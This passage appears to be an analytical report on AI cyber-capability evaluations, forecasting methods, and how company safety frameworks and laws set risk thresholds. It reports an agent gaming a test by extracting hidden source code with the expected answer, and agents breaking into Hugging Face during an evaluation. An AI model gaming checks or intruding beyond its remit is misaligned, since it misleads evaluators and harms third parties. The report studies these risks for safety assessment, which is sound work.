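End-to-end success jumps later for longer attacks, because they require a higher pass rate per step. An agent that passes 97% of steps would complete a 100-step attack 5% of the time, and one that passes 99% would complete it 37% of the time. An agent that usually completes a short cyber range may therefore still rarely complete a longer attack.

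### Are sudden abilities caused by the metric?

Researchers have had much the same argument about language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that extrapolating the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that some of these jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their evidence that scores such as exact match jump sharply while the probabilities that models assign to individual tokens improve smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the effect with a metric of the form *xⁿ*. If researchers test only a few models along such a curve, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but a linear metric shows no jump. The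 completion rate in the 32-step model has this form, with *n* equal to 32.

Later work disputed how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, and that some of these metrics, including the Brier score, measure the wrong thing. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each answer, so lower is better.

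On a test with four answer options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. One that always gives the first option 40% and the others 20% each has a score of 0.78. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, yet moving from the second model to the first lowers the score, which looks like progress.

The same paper compares models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. It concludes that abilities emerge when this loss reaches a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even with continuous metrics, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate. So the 2023 argument shows that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that every jump is created by the metric.

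*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it is sudden on a pass/fail metric but gradual on a finer one. The change is real either way for a company whose network an AI system can now take over. A forecaster needs to know whether the finer score predicts the pass/fail one. The average number of steps completed can mislead in the same way as the Brier score. It may rise because models get better at easy early steps, even if they make no progress on the step that stops them.

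### Does constant reliability fit The Last Ones?

The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In the constant-reliability model, that average implies that the agent passes each step 95.3% of the time and completes the range in about 21.6% of runs. But Opus 4.6 had not completed the range as of April 2026.

How surprising it is to see no completions depends on the number of runs. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per model on this range, while the AI Security Institute's later comparison with open-weight models averaged ten. If the completion rate were 21.6%, all five runs would fail 30% of the time, and all ten would fail 9% of the time.

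Even the 9% figure makes constant reliability look like a slightly worse fit than it is, because it comes from matching the average and ignores that no run finished. If ten runs all failed after an average of 16 steps, the agent passed 160 steps and failed ten. The best estimate of *p* is then 160/170, or 94.1%, which implies a completion rate of 14% and a 21% chance that all ten runs fail. The lack of completions is therefore only weak evidence against constant reliability.

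Mythos Preview also fits reasonably well. Its average of 22 steps implies a completion rate of 46%, and it completed three of ten runs. If the true rate were 46%, it would complete three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time.

The constant-reliability model fits the failed runs less well. Under that model, early failures are always the most common, because an agent can fail at step 30 only if it has passed the first 29. Failed runs should therefore average less than 15.5 steps whatever the value of *p*. The fitted values predict averages of 11.6 steps for Opus 4.6 and 13.5 for Mythos Preview, but the actual averages were 16 and about 17.7. With so few runs, either gap could be due to chance, but both suggest that the agents did better on the early steps than the model predicts, and worse on the later ones.

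One hard step would produce this pattern. Suppose an agent passes every step 99% of the time except step 17, which it passes 10% of the time. It would average 16 steps and complete the range in 7% of runs, so it would have a 47% chance of failing ten runs in a row. Now suppose a new model passes step 17 half the time and is otherwise no better. It would average 21 steps and complete the range in 37% of runs. Those figures are close to Mythos Preview's 22 steps and 30%, so progress on a single step could account for most of the difference between the two models.

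A few hard steps seem more likely than exactly one. GLM-5.2, for example, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, well before step 17. In real runs, an agent can also retry a failed step until it runs out of tokens, so *p* is the chance of passing a step within the budget. Later steps may look harder only because fewer tokens are left. The institute could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing the step at which each run ended.

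The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If an agent is equally reliable at every step, one that averages 16 steps should already finish occasionally, and completions should become more common as the average rises. If a hard step is stopping the agent, the average could stay at 16 for a year, and then completions could go from rare to common with one new model.

### Did partial progress give warning?

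On The Last Ones, partial progress gave earlier warning than completions did, at least in hindsight. Two months before Mythos Preview finished the range, Opus 4.6 was getting halfway on average, while the count of completions was still zero. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that agents also got further with larger token budgets. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau.

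A forecaster who assumed constant reliability would have given an agent that averaged 16 steps a 91% chance of at least one completion in ten runs. That forecast would have been slightly too early, which is the safer direction for an error. But this is only one case, and a harder step near the end could have made the error much larger.

On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and both Astra models succeeded in every finished run, so there was almost no warning. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". According to Thesis9, the institute had already revised its forecasts upwards several times during the year.

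Zero Energy had no numbered steps, but it also had no earlier trend to extrapolate on any score, because the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. Results from other ranges were a poor substitute. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Nobody could have predicted from that result that Sol would fail Zero Energy or that its successors would solve it easily.

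The constant-reliability model gives an idea of what a step count might have added. If Zero Energy were a chain of 32 equally hard steps, a model with a 5% completion rate would pass each step about 91% of the time and complete nearly ten steps on average. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 finished runs are compatible with a completion rate as low as 76%, which requires passing each step about 99% of the time. A gain of eight points per step would then turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds, and an average of ten steps would have been a better warning of that change than a completion score of zero.

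That comparison assumes that Sol was making measurable progress, which may not be true on a range with no planned route. Either way, evaluators could run older models on a new range as soon as it is ready, to see how performance has changed over time. If models from the past year reach successively later milestones, the range may not remain a useful test for long.

### How fast are cyber time horizons growing?

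Time horizons can rise before agents complete the hardest tasks, because an agent that always fails at 12-hour tasks still succeeds at some shorter ones. The AI Security Institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models and reports how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated eight months for cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

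The revision matters a great deal over a few years, because a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 each year, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Leaving out any single model moved the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, or 5.5 doublings more. Starting from 16 minutes, the older trend would have reached 12 hours in spring 2029 and the newer one in late 2027. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, succeeded in every run on all six tasks of eight hours or more.

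Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest cyber model of its time, so a forecast based on the strongest models would have given earlier dates, though probably not early enough. The institute doesn't know whether the two new models are a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. It also can't measure how far above the old trend they are, because they rarely failed. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six long tasks, and it solved the sixth every time when it had no token cap.

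The cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt probably hides some of the growth in horizons, because newer models benefit more from large budgets, as both the institute and McFadyen and colleagues found. The cap would have no effect on the doubling time if it reduced every model's horizon by the same factor.

For example, suppose an older model has a horizon of 20 minutes without the cap and 10 minutes with it, and a model released 9.4 months later has horizons of 160 and 40 minutes. The horizon then doubled every 3.1 months without the cap and every 4.7 months with it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results over a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. That would show the difference in doubling times, but only on tasks hard enough for models to fail without a cap.

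**The 80% criterion** mainly changes when a model reaches a given task length. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier time-horizon example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks about 11 months after they reach 50%, and they would reach 20% about 11 months before they reach 50%. Two forecasters who agree on the trend could therefore give dates almost two years apart if one uses a 20% success rate and the other uses 80%.

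The criterion does not affect the doubling time if the slope stays the same, and the institute's estimate of eight months applied to both 50% and 80%. If the slope changes, the 50% and 80% horizons double at different rates. Suppose the 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight in two years while the slope steepens from 0.6 to 0.8. The 50% horizon then doubles every eight months, while the 80% horizon grows from 12 minutes to 2.4 hours and doubles every 6.7 months.

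Cheating can also change a trend. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

The rule for scoring cheating can change an agent's success rate substantially. In a hypothetical case where an agent solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the runs with cheating are left out. If evaluators changed the rule between two models, readers could mistake the effect on the scores for a change in the rate of progress.

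### Forecasting rare successes from many samples

Another kind of forecast keeps the model fixed and predicts what will happen when people use it far more often than evaluators did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops a method for this based on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a harmful output. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful output.

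The method predicts how high the elicitation probability of the riskiest query will be as the number of queries, *n*, grows. If *p* is that highest probability, the researchers assume that

−ln(−ln *p*)

rises in a straight line with ln *n* once *n* is large. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it.

Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies ln *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Evaluators could therefore predict that a harmful output was likely without having seen one.

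Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of about a factor of 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

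For cyber evaluations, the equivalent of a query could be a target network. Evaluators might measure an agent's success rate on 100 networks and forecast its success rate on the most vulnerable of 10,000. This would be expensive. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific text, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating thousands of answers. An intrusion can succeed in many ways and may take hundreds of commands, so evaluators have to run the agent. At $85 a run, 300 runs on a single network would cost about $25,000 and produce only about three successes if the true rate were 1%.

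The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will use later and that attackers don't adapt. Its forecasts apply only to the tested model, and they are most useful for deciding whether a model that looks safe in a small test will stay safe among millions of users. Trends in average steps or time horizons are used to forecast what later models will be able to do.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast, the chance that at least one of *n* queries has a risk above some level *τ*. If *F* is the share of queries at or below that level, the chance is 1 − *Fⁿ*. The same formula can be applied to network attacks. Suppose that for one company in 1,000, an agent has more than a 10% chance of a successful breach. An attacker who picks 1,000 companies at random then has a 63% chance of including at least one such company.

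## Which scores do company safety frameworks and laws rely on?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety policy with capability thresholds, but none publishes a score that would put a model over a cyber threshold. The thresholds are written descriptions, and company staff judge whether test results match them.

| Policy and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Make cyber operations easier to scale up, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
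| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a hardened target is one with strong, up-to-date protections. The High wording comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

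OpenAI's levels mostly describe what a model can do without human help, so end-to-end success is the most natural score for them. But a model has to meet only one of the conditions for a level, so one that writes zero-day exploits can be Critical even if it can't carry out a whole attack.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares attackers who have the model with attackers who have no generative AI, so the natural score is uplift, or how much the model helps attackers. A model could reach the framework's threshold without completing an attack alone, if it made a difficult stage easy for enough attackers. Expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are and what they target, which no test of the model can measure.

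The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Earlier versions also listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped them. A model that takes over every cyber range would therefore not cross any of the current thresholds on that evidence alone. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework it wrote for a California law.

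The policy names no deciding tests because, Anthropic writes, it can't "give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its experience with more specific rules was mixed. According to Anthropic (2026), an early version of the policy specified an autonomy test based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but staff had replaced those tasks by the next round of testing. That version also required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic's methods couldn't predict abilities well enough to confirm that margin.

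### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites those tests and expert views but gives no scores.

The announcement led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and to monitor every use of the model with tools, even though it had not yet decided that the model was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, but that pause followed a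 separate incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had tightened its controls 25 days earlier, without waiting for a firm finding. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

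The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave the model a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work.

In the browser test, the model took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the browser build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, the model went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

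These tests closely match the exploit condition in the Critical threshold, because the flaws were previously unknown, the targets were real and the model worked without human help. But the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes tests on only one browser and one operating system in detail and gives no success rate. It also had some evidence from a wider range of targets. Irregular used the same model to find zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, although it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

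### What each score would have implied

OpenAI also ran automated tests, which used different scoring rules. The figures below combine its system card with results that OpenAI published as charts.

| Test | What counts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Partial credit, pooled over five attempts | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Code execution through the intended bug | 42.4% | 30.3% |
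| SRE-Bench, one attempt | All six objectives in a reverse-engineering task | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | The same, with the best attempt counted | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Capturing a flag, mostly through unknown flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% |

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the tests needed to show whether Astra belonged a level above it.

Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench under partial-credit scoring, but Sol already had 78.5%, and OpenAI had not published a cut-off between the two scores. The perfect score is also weak evidence because Astra needed only one successful attempt in five to earn full marks for a bug. In one task, it failed to exploit the bug it had been given and instead ran its own code using a different bug it recalled from 2024. ExploitBench also supplies the bugs, so it doesn't test whether a model can find unknown ones, which is what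 the Critical threshold is about.

The difference between the models looks modest when measured by completion rate on ExploitGym, where Astra failed more than half the challenges. If the Critical rating had required 50% success, Astra would have stayed at High with Sol, while a 20% requirement would have put both models at Critical. On Sandbox Bench, Astra solved ten of 22 challenges and Sol solved one. That test fits the threshold's wording more closely because all but one of its flaws were unknown, but it has too few challenges to give a precise rate.

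**Counting any success** supports the Critical rating most clearly. The model broke into a current browser and a hardened operating system, so it is evidently capable of such attacks, whatever its success rate. A single success may be enough for an attacker, because the same exploit can work on millions of computers.

The same rule gives the opposite answer on Irregular's hardest targets, where there were no successes. This disagreement probably comes from different ideas of what "hardened" means, and averaging the scores differently wouldn't resolve it.

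Little of the published evidence concerned **uplift**. OpenAI's threat model covers whether Astra reduces the skill, time and money an attack requires, but the company's expert-led tests deliberately excluded human help. Those tests therefore can't show how much faster a skilled attacker would work with the model, or whether a novice could use it at all.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a few demonstrated successes and expert judgement. That seems right for a threshold about what a model can do, since the browser exploit would have shown a capability even if the average score had been low. The same kind of evidence would have been a poor basis for deciding that the model was safe, because if the experts had tried two targets and failed on both, Astra might still have succeeded on a third.

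The evidence for the threshold's other condition, complete attacks on hardened targets, was less direct. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at Irregular's long attack scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results would have strengthened the case, despite that test's limits, but they appeared after the decision.

### Warning levels at Google DeepMind

Google has a formal version of the warning that OpenAI gave in August. Its framework sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert can depend on test results, expert opinion or other information, and Google publishes no numbers for it.

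When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. It may add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason or Google became more willing to accept the risk, because they can't see the old or new threshold. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

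Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro by how much it could cut the cost of an attack. The choice of score would have mattered for this model, which had a near-perfect result on single-skill challenges but completed no full attacks. The first result would be alarming under a rule about skills at expensive stages, while a rule about complete attacks would put the model well below the threshold.

The later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' record of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. This resembles Astra's status in August, when the evidence was strong enough to require attention but not to settle the question. However, OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards while a model is still in development, whereas Google's framework requires the remaining risk of cyber misuse to be acceptable only before release to outside users.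 Google's framework also recommends protecting the model against theft.

Google can also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if another company has already released a similarly capable model with weak safeguards. Two models with identical scores could therefore face different requirements because one came out later.

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. They cover weapons and misaligned AI systems but not cyber, so an alert remains the only formal step below the critical cyber level.

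### Biology has published cut-offs

OpenAI publishes numerical cut-offs for biology, called "indicative thresholds". It uses the four tests below to help decide whether a model reaches the High level, where the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts refusals as successes, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

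| Test | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds two of the cut-offs on its ordinary score and three on its adjusted score. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, but has not published a rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass.

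Three of these cut-offs are set at roughly the 80th percentile of experts, and the tacit knowledge cut-off is the score of the experts' most common answers. A model that scores above them answers such questions better than most specialists, but that doesn't show that a novice using the model could do the lab work. The virology test gives no partial credit. Each question lists several statements, and the model must select every true one and no false ones. Counting each correct judgement separately would raise the scores of both models and experts, so the 31% cut-off makes sense only with this scoring rule.

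Dangerous capabilities are probably easier to demonstrate directly in cyber than in biology. Evaluators can let a model attack a real browser in a closed laboratory, but they can't safely let it build a biological weapon, so they have to compare its answers with experts' answers. That may explain why OpenAI sets cut-offs in biology and relies on demonstrations in cyber.

### Triggers based on the pace of AI research

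Developers can also watch their own rate of progress instead of testing a model on research tasks. All three companies have a threshold of this kind:

- Anthropic's applies when AI doubles the pace of progress.
- Google's applies when the use of AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, with no figure attached.
- OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes, at the Critical level for self-improvement, a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

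Google gives a good reason to use internal evidence when judging how much a model speeds up AI research. Outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into speeding up that research than a leading AI company does, and the company can see the model's effect on its own work. Tests of misuse are different because they have to allow for attackers who may get more out of a model than its developer does.

Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", is that progress is twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For the second condition, automation must also plausibly account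 for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain (3 × 3). At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Meeting this threshold takes more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency and computing power each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve ninefold in a year while computing power still tripled. The combined gain would be 27-fold, which is only 1.5 times the normal pace because 27 equals 9 to the power 1.5. To reach 81 without faster growth in computing power, efficiency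 would have to improve 27-fold, three times its normal pace. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold refers to progress in overall capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, since readers could have taken the earlier wording either way.

A pace threshold still depends on a score to measure progress. If developers used time horizons, a fall in the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, as in the UK AI Security Institute's revised estimate for cyber tasks, would be 1.7 times the earlier pace, below the threshold of twice that pace. A doubling time of four months would meet it. Because 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates, one could show a doubled pace while the other did not.

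In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this acceleration with access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

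The interval is so wide that whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the standard of proof. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be well below the threshold, and at 3 times it would be far above. METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, a comparison with that period would understate how much AI has sped up progress.

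METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. That is below two, but much too close to rule out a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, and it treats the threshold as an early warning.

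On 2 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Four days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it concluded, with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

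Both conclusions can be correct, because the policy applies when Anthropic observes a doubling or expects one. Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark results show a faster trend only after the research behind it is finished. But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a score. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its timing. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it.

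Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans include recording all critical AI-development activity, using AI to search those records for security threats, and publishing risk reports that outside experts review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security against the most capable states, but Anthropic doesn't commit to adopt them unless others do. The written rules were stricter before February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule would have stopped training unless the company could be certain of safety.

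OpenAI still relies on tests for its High level of self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra did not reach. One uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), below OpenAI's indicative threshold. A model could pass such a test without speeding up research much if debugging isn't what slows researchers down. A threshold for the pace of research avoids that problem, but separating the effect of AI from that of more staff or computing power requires further analysis.

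### What the laws require

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. All three laws let developers choose which score to use.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role in them. The law doesn't specify a test or a passing score, so a developer can use the average number of steps completed, the rate of full task completion or expert judgement.

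Its definition of catastrophic risk does favour different kinds of evidence for different threats. It covers a model that gives expert-level assistance with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is a form of uplift, but for cyberattacks it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, which is closer to end-to-end success. A model that greatly helps human hackers but never completes an attack alone could therefore fall outside the cyber part of the definition, even though Google's threshold might cover it.

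SB 53 may also discourage developers from publishing numerical thresholds, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A promise to act at a 50% completion rate is easier to enforce than a promise to act on "severe" uplift, which leaves more room for interpretation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is due to apply from January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* describes the reasoning behind such transparency laws as collecting evidence first and considering mandatory testing or safeguards later.

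The EU's rules on evaluation are more detailed. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed.

Under the code, providers should define risk tiers by model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Providers also have to allow a safety margin and estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must give the model enough tools and computing power to match what realistic attackers could use, so they cannot rely on a very small token budget to keep a score low.

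The requirement for measurable tiers comes closest to prescribing a score, but the provider still chooses what to measure. The code accepts benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, among other methods, and doesn't rank them. Its description of cyber risk covers lowering barriers for attackers and automating parts of an attack, so either uplift or autonomous success could be relevant. The expected harm at severe scale that Google refers to would be hard to measure without a more precise definition.

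The thresholds these laws do set concern the size of the developer, the model or the harm. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

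## On which score should a risk threshold rest?

The law lets developers choose their own score, so it matters which scores are good choices. Gekker and colleagues argue that a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and allow experts who read the results to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Average steps, full completions and per-stage uplift each meet some of these criteria well and others badly.

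### The case for each score

The main argument for using average steps is that this score rises before a model completes any task end to end. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people know when a model is approaching one. They can't know this from a completion count that stays at zero.

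The average is also more stable than the completion rate. Model B in the six-step example averaged 3.2 steps over ten runs, with a standard error of about 0.6 steps, or 18% of the average. Its completion rate of 30% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, nearly half the rate.

But the average number of steps a model completes is only loosely connected to the threat. No particular harm to a company begins when that average passes 16 of 32, so 16 is hard to defend as a cut-off over 14 or 20.

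A full completion is much closer than partial progress to the event people fear. A developer can argue that completing 22 steps isn't dangerous, but an agent that has taken over a simulated network can clearly take over networks like it. Small differences between tests also matter less if one completion is enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, according to Anterola and colleagues, while the UK AI Security Institute reported three of ten. Both results would cross a threshold of one completion, but only the second would cross a threshold of 25%.

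But a threshold based on completions can miss the danger from people working with AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them, all within a month. They also describe a state-sponsored espionage campaign, reported that November, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. No model had completed The Last Ones by then, so a threshold that required completing it wouldn't have covered the models these attackers used.

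An uplift rule is designed for such cases. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. They recommend also testing the AI alone, to show whether people contribute anything or just pass on its work. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

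Uplift is the hardest of the three scores to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold rise in success. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes about 31 people in each group, but detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, which is also fivefold, takes about 470 in each. RAND's randomised cyber trial had 157 people in total.

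### Which model does each rule catch?

Model A reached step 5 of 6 in all ten runs but never finished, while Model B finished three runs and stopped after step 2 in the other seven. The uplift rules below require safeguards if a model raises a chosen attacker's success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least four steps | caught (5.0) | missed (3.2) |
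| At least one completion in ten runs | missed (0) | caught (3) |
| Uplift to a person who can do only step 6 | caught (0% to 100%) | missed (0% to 30%) |
| Uplift to a person who can do only step 3 | missed (0% to 0%) | caught (0% to 100%) |

The uplift rule can catch either model, depending on which attacker the evaluators choose. They could avoid this by testing several kinds of attacker and using the largest uplift, but each extra kind requires more participants.

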